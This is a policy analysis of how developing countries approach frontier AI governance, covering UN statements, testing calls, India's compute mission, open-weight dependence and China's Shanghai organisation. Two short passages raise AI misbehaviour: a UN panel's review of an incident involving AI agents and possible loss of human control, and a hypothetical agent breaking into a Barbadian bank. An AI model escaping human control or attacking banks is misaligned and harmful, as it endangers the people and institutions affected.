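Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired that month's General Assembly debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that many of the 128 asked who designs AI, who benefits and who is accountable for harm.

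Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, spoke at a Security Council session where Altman and Amodei were also guests. She said that developing countries must not become mere users of technology designed elsewhere or recipients of standards they had little part in shaping. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could leave them "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere".

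Wagner and Briceño both treat imported rules as a form of dependence, much like imported technology. That is close to the effect version of the suspicion, but neither wants fewer rules. Briceño's other fears, such as displaced workers and exposed critical systems, are mostly about the results of poor governance. A government that shared these fears would want to help write strong rules.

The promise of growth helps explain why so many delegations also want more AI. The International Monetary Fund said in July that AI could raise output in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4 per cent over ten years under the right conditions. In August the World Bank said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. If income per head normally grew by 1.5 per cent a year, a century of growth would multiply it by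 about 4.4, while the IMF's figure would add only 4 per cent to output beyond the growth already expected. A finance minister who believed the World Bank would see any delay as a terrible loss, and would be less willing to wait for better tests than one who believed the IMF.

### A call for control of frontier models

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published the most direct request for limits that any Southern leaders have signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify that companies and countries follow them, and bring governments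 together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

The original list had 22 people, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. Under a broad definition of "developing country", Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also count, which brings the total to seven. By the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed.

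The call addresses two common Southern complaints. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and they want all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask for no chip controls and do not mention protecting anyone's lead. Ruto and Ramaphosa could therefore support tests for frontier models without helping the United States hold back China. However, the text does not specify who would pay for the expertise or how many votes Kenya would have in the new institution.

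India and China had not signed by 22 September, but neither had the United States, Britain, France or Japan (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Most of the countries with leading AI companies, or ambitions to have them, stayed out, while smaller economies in both hemispheres joined, so the division was not between North and South. For countries that will mostly buy frontier AI from others, international testing carries little commercial risk and might give them information they could not obtain alone.

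Guterres welcomed the initiative. The UN's scientific panel had also examined an incident involving AI agents and described the possible loss of human control as a collective security concern, so developing countries have some expert advice on frontier risk from outside the companies.

### Barbados asks for an off switch

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI's risks, with shared approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not implement the rules on their own. Because he announced the call himself, it is better evidence of his own position than of how many governments would sign.

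Guterres, who wants a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, also said that AI models must not develop faster than people's capacity to keep them safe. Amodei makes the same case for pacing.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, has approached the dangers of AI from a buyer's position. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier company should be liable when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should hold a "kill switch" for shutting out that company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that buyers should have the power to switch a product off as a condition of buying it. The US government had used that power in June over models that people abroad relied on.

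Such a switch would help if a model misbehaved inside a Barbadian ministry, but it would not stop an agent in an American data centre from attacking a bank in Bridgetown, because the agent could do so even if no customer in Barbados had access to it. Making the company pay might deter such attacks better, if a Barbadian court could enforce its judgment abroad. Barbados has about 280,000 people and cannot make a large company accept special terms by threatening to stop buying.

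French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. If enough governments adopted such conditions together, small importers might get protections that only larger markets could negotiate alone.

Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, but she also believes that only governments willing to regulate can rein in concentrated power. People who suspect that safety warnings are a bid to keep frontier AI in the North expect regulation to concentrate AI further, while Mottley thinks the concentration has already happened, partly because of a lack of regulation.

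### Comparing the signatures

The table compares four texts whose supporters are known by name. The figures for the Finnish–Norwegian call are from its original list.

| Text | Countries | Developing countries, narrow count | Developing countries, wide count | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 8 | 13 | Limits, in general terms |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | 89 | 36 | 45 | Access |
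| BRICS declaration, September 2026 | 11 | 7 | 10 | Access and a seat |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 | 2 | 7 | Limits, with access to expertise |

Calls for access to AI attract more Southern signatures than calls for limits on it. Of the eight developing countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Only Kenya was an original signatory of the Finnish–Norwegian call.

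The count of 36 signatures to two exaggerates the difference in support, though. Governments already had delegations at a large summit in India, and the declaration committed them to nothing. The Finnish–Norwegian call had only just come out and was still open to new signatories. Some leaders may not have considered it yet, and others may have wanted a clearer promise of money before signing.

### How common open accusation is

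Ten Southern statements from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the balance of positions. Two each came from South Africa and India, and one each from Pakistan, Costa Rica, Brazil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Belize and Barbados. Six are requests for a say in rules that others make, four are requests for some form of access, and two, from Ramaphosa and Mottley, are calls for limits on AI companies. The statements by Jaishankar, Ramaphosa and Mottley each fit two of these categories, and the Indian technology ministry's refusal to pause fits none. Nobody in any of the ten calls the safety warnings or rules a plot.

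This sample is small and uneven. The Straits Times quotes only a few of the 128 delegations that raised AI in New York, and one of the others may have said something harsher. Chinese state newspapers do accuse American executives of using safety to contain China, but China's leaders have mostly asked for access in the BRICS texts they have signed.

The most open official accusation at the UN came from the American president, Donald Trump, who told the General Assembly that the people predicting death from AI were "the very same people" who had made failed predictions about global warming. But the conspiracy he alleges would help China rather than keep AI in the North.

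Fear of retaliation may keep some Southern governments quiet. Bot Populi notes that the Trump administration began a tariff offensive against Brazil a month after the Rio statement, partly over Brazil's regulation of American social media, and that India faced pressure to give up digital taxes and controls on data. The link to the AI statement is loose, because Trump also cited Brazil's prosecution of its former president Jair Bolsonaro. But a government that depends on American chips and customers has good reason to phrase its complaints carefully. This may be why ministers speak of inclusion while activists, who have less to lose, speak of neocolonialism.

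Fear cannot explain everything, however. India called the nuclear treaty discriminatory for decades while it needed Western technology, and BRICS leaders were willing to criticise those who withhold money from the UN. Governments convinced that AI safety was a pretext would probably have found some indirect way to say so. The simpler explanation is that most of them are unsure how dangerous frontier AI is but definitely want to use it and have a say in governing it.

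### What the public thinks

Opinion polls give little reason to think that the North simply fears AI while the South welcomes it. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States and nearly as high in Brazil.

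Pew also found that medians of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country to do so. An American body that approved models for the whole world would therefore start with considerable distrust in rich and poor countries alike.

Trust in companies seems to be higher in parts of the South. In a 2025 poll of 30 countries by the research company Ipsos, people in Indonesia and Thailand were much more likely than Americans or Canadians to trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Ipsos polls people online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Those people are the most likely to use AI already, so the results reveal little about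 the views of people without internet access. Neither pollster asked whether warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them, so the polls don't show how many people believe the confinement claim.

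## What countries are doing to avoid dependence

When Washington suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Indian companies lost a service they had started to build on. A country that relies on foreign AI can also lose access to newer models or chips, and it has little influence over how foreign developers design and test their products. Southern governments and researchers have responded in several ways, each of which addresses only some of these problems.

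### Building models in India

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.2 billion. According to the Financial Express article *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44 per cent of the money is for computing power and 19 per cent is for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other developers adapt. Work on safe and trusted AI gets 0.2 per cent, a little over $2 million.

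India's government mostly subsidises the use of computing hardware rather than owning it. Fifteen approved companies rent chips to start-ups and researchers, who pay about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour. More than 45,000 chips were available by June 2026. The government has also picked 20 proposals for Indian models to support, 12 large and eight small, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

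In November the technology ministry unveiled three models that Indian companies had built under the mission. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters. Even if all of them were active, training it on 7.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than an eighth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. EKA-1 is a long way from the frontier, but a ministry can run it on computers with no internet connection, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. An American order could have stopped work on the other two models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, during training, because the company behind them used Google's chips in Google's cloud.

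So far the mission has had more money than it could use. The ministry spent only 0.2 billion rupees in the first year, cut the second year's budget from 20 billion to 8 billion, and has 10 billion for the current year. If the ministry spends all of that, it will have used about 18 per cent of the mission's five-year budget in three years.

Many of the chips seem to be idle too. Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of them sit unused, although they cost less than the market rate. Official figures also suggest low use, since the 9.3 million hours of processor time that the government had allocated by July would keep 45,000 chips busy for less than nine days. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, blames weak demand. Few Indian start-ups train their own models, and the big IT services companies prefer global clouds because their customers are all over the world. Officials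 want 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, but these will do little for India's independence if most stay idle.

The underspending complicates Mohandas Pai's proposal, made after the June suspension, for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year. The mission's allocation this year is a fiftieth of that. The allocation for a broader government scheme for research, development and innovation was closer, at 200 billion rupees in 2025–26.

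More money could help the few companies that train large models. India's government is due to take 1–2 per cent of Sarvam AI in return for subsidised computing, as part of a $300 million funding round, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. One of Sarvam's investors thinks a trillion-parameter model would cost $500–600 million, and the whole round would cover little more than half of that.

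Sridhar Vembu of Zoho would rather avoid such bills. Kumari reports that he thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and wants India to keep its options open rather than get locked into the rivalry between the United States and China. He favours broad research and small models, which are cheap to train and need few chips to run. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the technology ministry, also sees uses for small models in particular industries.

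Small models are least useful in computer security, where the June suspension hurt most. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam calls AI a "weapon system" and wants India to build its own defences against people who misuse it. A bank whose attackers have a frontier model probably needs a comparable model to find its weaknesses before they do. Vembu's approach could therefore end India's dependence for routine work, such as answering questions about a government scheme, but leave it in place for the work that most worries security teams.

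All these efforts rely on foreign hardware. Jitin Prasada, a technology minister, told parliament in August that India's computing system "draws on globally sourced GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models.

### Brazil's plan and Africa's languages

Brazil's national AI plan commits $4.25 billion through 2028, or about $20 a person, compared with less than $1 in India. But committed money is not always spent, as India's record shows. Since November, Brazilian-owned companies have also needed American licences to import advanced chips, so even a fully funded data centre could be delayed.

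The Masakhane African Language Hub works on AI for African languages, a part of the problem that money for chips would not solve. Its director, Chenai Chair, said in February that it was working on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). At the same event, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained why translation alone is not enough. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means that she has "thrown away water", and an AI system that interpreted this literally could miss an emergency.

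Africans who collect such expressions can use them to improve any model they can get, whether it comes from California, Hangzhou or Lagos. No foreign government can take this data away from them. But having the data doesn't guarantee access to a good model, and a foreign company that obtains the data may profit from it instead.

### What a downloaded model secures

For most countries, the quickest way to become less dependent is to download an open-weight model, which will often be Chinese. Once a hospital has the weights on its own computers, neither the developer nor any government can switch the model off remotely, and the hospital can keep its patients' records in the country. Krishnan wants a "judicious mix" of open and closed models, and has warned that closed ones may send Indian data abroad and learn from it. Indian officials are turning to open-weight models partly for this reason,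 according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*.

A downloaded model does not improve on its own. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were six to eight months behind the American frontier. If developers stopped releasing new ones, then a year later a country relying on the existing models would be 18 to 20 months behind, unless it had improved them itself. Alibaba and DeepSeek have no obligation to keep publishing weights. According to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026), China has also not set clear limits on open-source AI, so the state could one day forbid a release.

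The weights are also useless without chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so it takes 25 of them just to load the model. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts this to seven, usually with some loss of quality. Serving a whole country would take many more. Still, chips already in a Nairobi data centre will keep working whatever Washington decides, so a country that has both the weights and the chips can keep what it has, though it may not be able to expand.

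Users have least control over the design. The developer chooses the training data, the languages and the topics that a model avoids. Many Chinese models won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a school in Accra that downloads one will get the same refusals unless someone trains them out. The Irish Times points out that developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data to themselves, so a user cannot easily find out why a model behaves as it does. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but a country with few AI engineers may not notice what needs changing.

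### China's offers

At the BRICS summit in September, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the group. He said China would support joint work on large language models and hold seminars and training courses, according to Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026). The proposal specifies no funding and does not promise that Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models. The BRICS declaration, which the leaders released the day before Xi made the proposal, does not mention it. ETV Bharat takes the omission as a sign that India and the United Arab Emirates are not convinced, but the timing makes it weak evidence.

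In July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and 30 countries access to a Chinese early-warning system for bad weather, Fortune (2026) reported. If the training places were shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each country could train about seven or eight people a year. That could help a small ministry, but it could not make much difference to a country's ability to build AI.

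China's most ambitious offer is a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and most of South-East Asia. Others, including Togo, Sudan and Vietnam, had brought the number of founding members to 38 by 12 August. None belongs to the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies. Seven of the 11 BRICS countries have signed, but India has not.

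Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to help members coordinate standards, train people and develop open-source AI, and to run a platform matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Each member has one vote in a council that tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend for a quorum. With 38 members, as few as 18 votes could pass a decision, and China could neither pass nor block one alone.

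Equal votes may matter less than who does the preparatory work. Anna Sytnik, a Russian analyst on the BRICS–Russia Expert Council, wrote in the newspaper Kommersant that the agreement provides no permanent, independent scientific body, although the organisation will help coordinate technical standards. The agreement allows donations from governments, companies and individuals without capping any donor's share or requiring a public register. A rich member could therefore pay for much of the work that shapes the council's choices. Sytnik's criticisms are more persuasive because she supports Russian participation.

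The agreement creating the organisation needs three ratifications to come into force. China ratified it first, on 6 November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) and Beijing Daily. Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian site Klerk.ru said the agreement came into force on 26 November, but the same article gives that as the date Russia's own decree took effect, so a third ratification is probably still needed. Magliveras points out that the organisation could then start work with only three members.

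The agreement does not require any Chinese company to supply a model or a chip. Members gain training and a forum, and perhaps better terms when they buy from China. They would swap some dependence on the United States for dependence on China. That may still be an improvement, because a country with two suppliers can bargain with both.

The United States may make it harder for countries to use both American and Chinese suppliers. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition on technology supply chains that rivals the Chinese system, and Kazakhstan has joined both. According to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries could be expelled from Pax Silica if they also join the Chinese system. The warning is only a draft, but a country that had to choose would lose the bargaining power of having two suppliers.

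### Making exclusion costly

Rohit Saxena and Nidhi Singh, who likened AI rules to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, want India to supply things the rest of the AI industry cannot do without. In The New Indian Express, they propose that India build small language models that follow the pattern of its public identity and payment systems. Google, for instance, had to connect its payment app to India's network and follow Indian rules to reach Indian customers. They also suggest betting on hardware such as photonics, which the Indian Institutes of Technology in Madras and Delhi are already investing in.

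India's government is spending far more on chips than on AI. In July the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for the second stage of its semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is about 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The programme aims to meet 75 per cent of India's chip demand domestically by 2030, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). Most of the chips a country uses go into products such as phones, cars and appliances, so India could reach that target and still import every advanced AI processor.

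The payments example also shows the limits of this kind of leverage. India can set terms for companies that want its customers, but the June order came from the Commerce Department, which does not depend on Indian customers. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that India was already Anthropic's second-largest market. That did not protect Indian users from the order.

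Taking part in Pax Silica, an American coalition, did not guarantee countries access to AI technology. India joined in February and lost access to Fable four months later. Singapore also takes part, but in November the US government put it on the list of places that need licences for advanced chips.

India would gain more influence by supplying something nobody else can make than by having many customers. A country in that position is harder to exclude, but other governments also have more reason to pressure it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the United States could not cut the Netherlands off from the industry without serious harm to itself. But the US government pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China, and the Dutch government agreed.

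India already has many chip design engineers and might end its dependence on other countries in that field, though doing so would take years. Few other developing countries have enough engineers or a large enough market to try.

### Testing models from the South

Some researchers hope to gain influence by doing safety work that Northern institutes neglect. The Global South AI Safety Research Network began as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit in February. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro and the Global Center on AI Governance.

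Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the network's first year, Digital Watch reports. The network would write tests of how models perform in many languages, classify the harms AI does to women so people can report them consistently, and draw up guidelines for governments that buy AI. It would also develop better ways of evaluating AI, starting with its effects on jobs, and check whether health systems built on language models are useful to doctors.

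None of the five projects tests for cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers Amodei's plan is about. The network can show a health ministry that a chatbot fails in the country's main language, but the ministry would still depend on others to find out whether a frontier model was dangerous in these ways.

The network has no legal powers. At the same summit, leading AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of the models' performance in many languages. Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, said the network could help to check whether the companies keep these promises. The promises are voluntary, and Amir Banifatemi of the IT services company Cognizant told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

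Aneja thinks governments could use their purchasing to pressure developers. If several health ministries refused to buy a system that failed the network's tests, the developer would lose money. This doesn't require a treaty or permission from Washington. It works best on companies that want to sell in poor countries, but a frontier company with more American customers than it can serve might not care.

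Having an official safety institute gives a country access to another set of discussions. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said Kenya was the only Southern country in the international network of such institutes, not counting Singapore, which is also a member. He called the new research network "timely but also late". Aneja expects that many developing countries will not have their own institutes soon, and India has planned one but not yet set it up.

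A good institute could tell its government which warnings to believe and which substitute model to use. That would not stop a supplier from suddenly withdrawing a model, but it would make the withdrawal less damaging.

### Trading limits for access

A few proposals would change the rules so countries that accept limits on AI also get help or access. The table lists the main ones.

| Proposal | Limits on AI | What developing countries would get | Support so far |
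|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa's BRICS mechanism | Independent evaluation, incident reports and stronger safeguards | Investment in their own AI capacity | He proposed it the day after BRICS leaders adopted their declaration |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Mandatory tests before release | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries |
| Guterres's framework and fund | Shared approaches to testing, independent oversight | A global fund for AI capacity | A call for governments to begin talks |
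| Southern civil society coalitions | A moratorium on some uses and a binding treaty on companies | A public computing facility and international funding | The two coalitions that wrote it |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | None so far | Training, one vote each and a platform to match supply with demand | 38 founding members, ratified by China and accepted by Russia |

None of these measures would oblige a company or its government to keep supplying a model. The Shanghai organisation's platform comes closest to a scheme for sharing access, but it would only introduce buyers to sellers. Guaranteeing supply would require the United States to limit its export-control powers, and no American proposal would do that.

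A smaller guarantee might be easier to get. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos, its older models went on working for everyone. Washington could promise several months' notice before withdrawing any model that has been on sale for, say, a year. It would give up little security, since rivals often match a model's abilities within a year. A hospital using the model would have time to move to another system.

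Some people at the Shanghai conference in July wanted access to AI to come before regulation. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries must first be able to take part in the AI economy, according to Chen's *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026). That makes sense for a Mongolian start-up, but it is a poor argument against testing the most capable American and Chinese models, because their developers are already well established.

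Developing countries could also pool their money to train a model. At $600 million, the high end of the estimate for a trillion-parameter model, the cost would average about $16 million for each of the 38 founders of the Shanghai organisation. China and Brazil could pay more so that Togo paid less. Getting the chips would be harder than raising the money, because Russia and Iran are under American embargoes and the November rule restricts chip sales to data centres that do a lot of computing for Chinese companies. Using Chinese-made chips would avoid the American rules but make the project dependent on Beijing.

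The members would then have to agree on who could use the model and whether to publish its weights. Publishing them would let every member, and anyone else, keep a copy that nobody could take away.

Countries such as Togo can vote mainly in organisations that have little power over the release of AI models. Togo will have the same vote as China in the Shanghai organisation, but developers don't need that organisation's approval to release a model. Amodei's plan would give Togo no vote, while the American government could block the release of the leading models.
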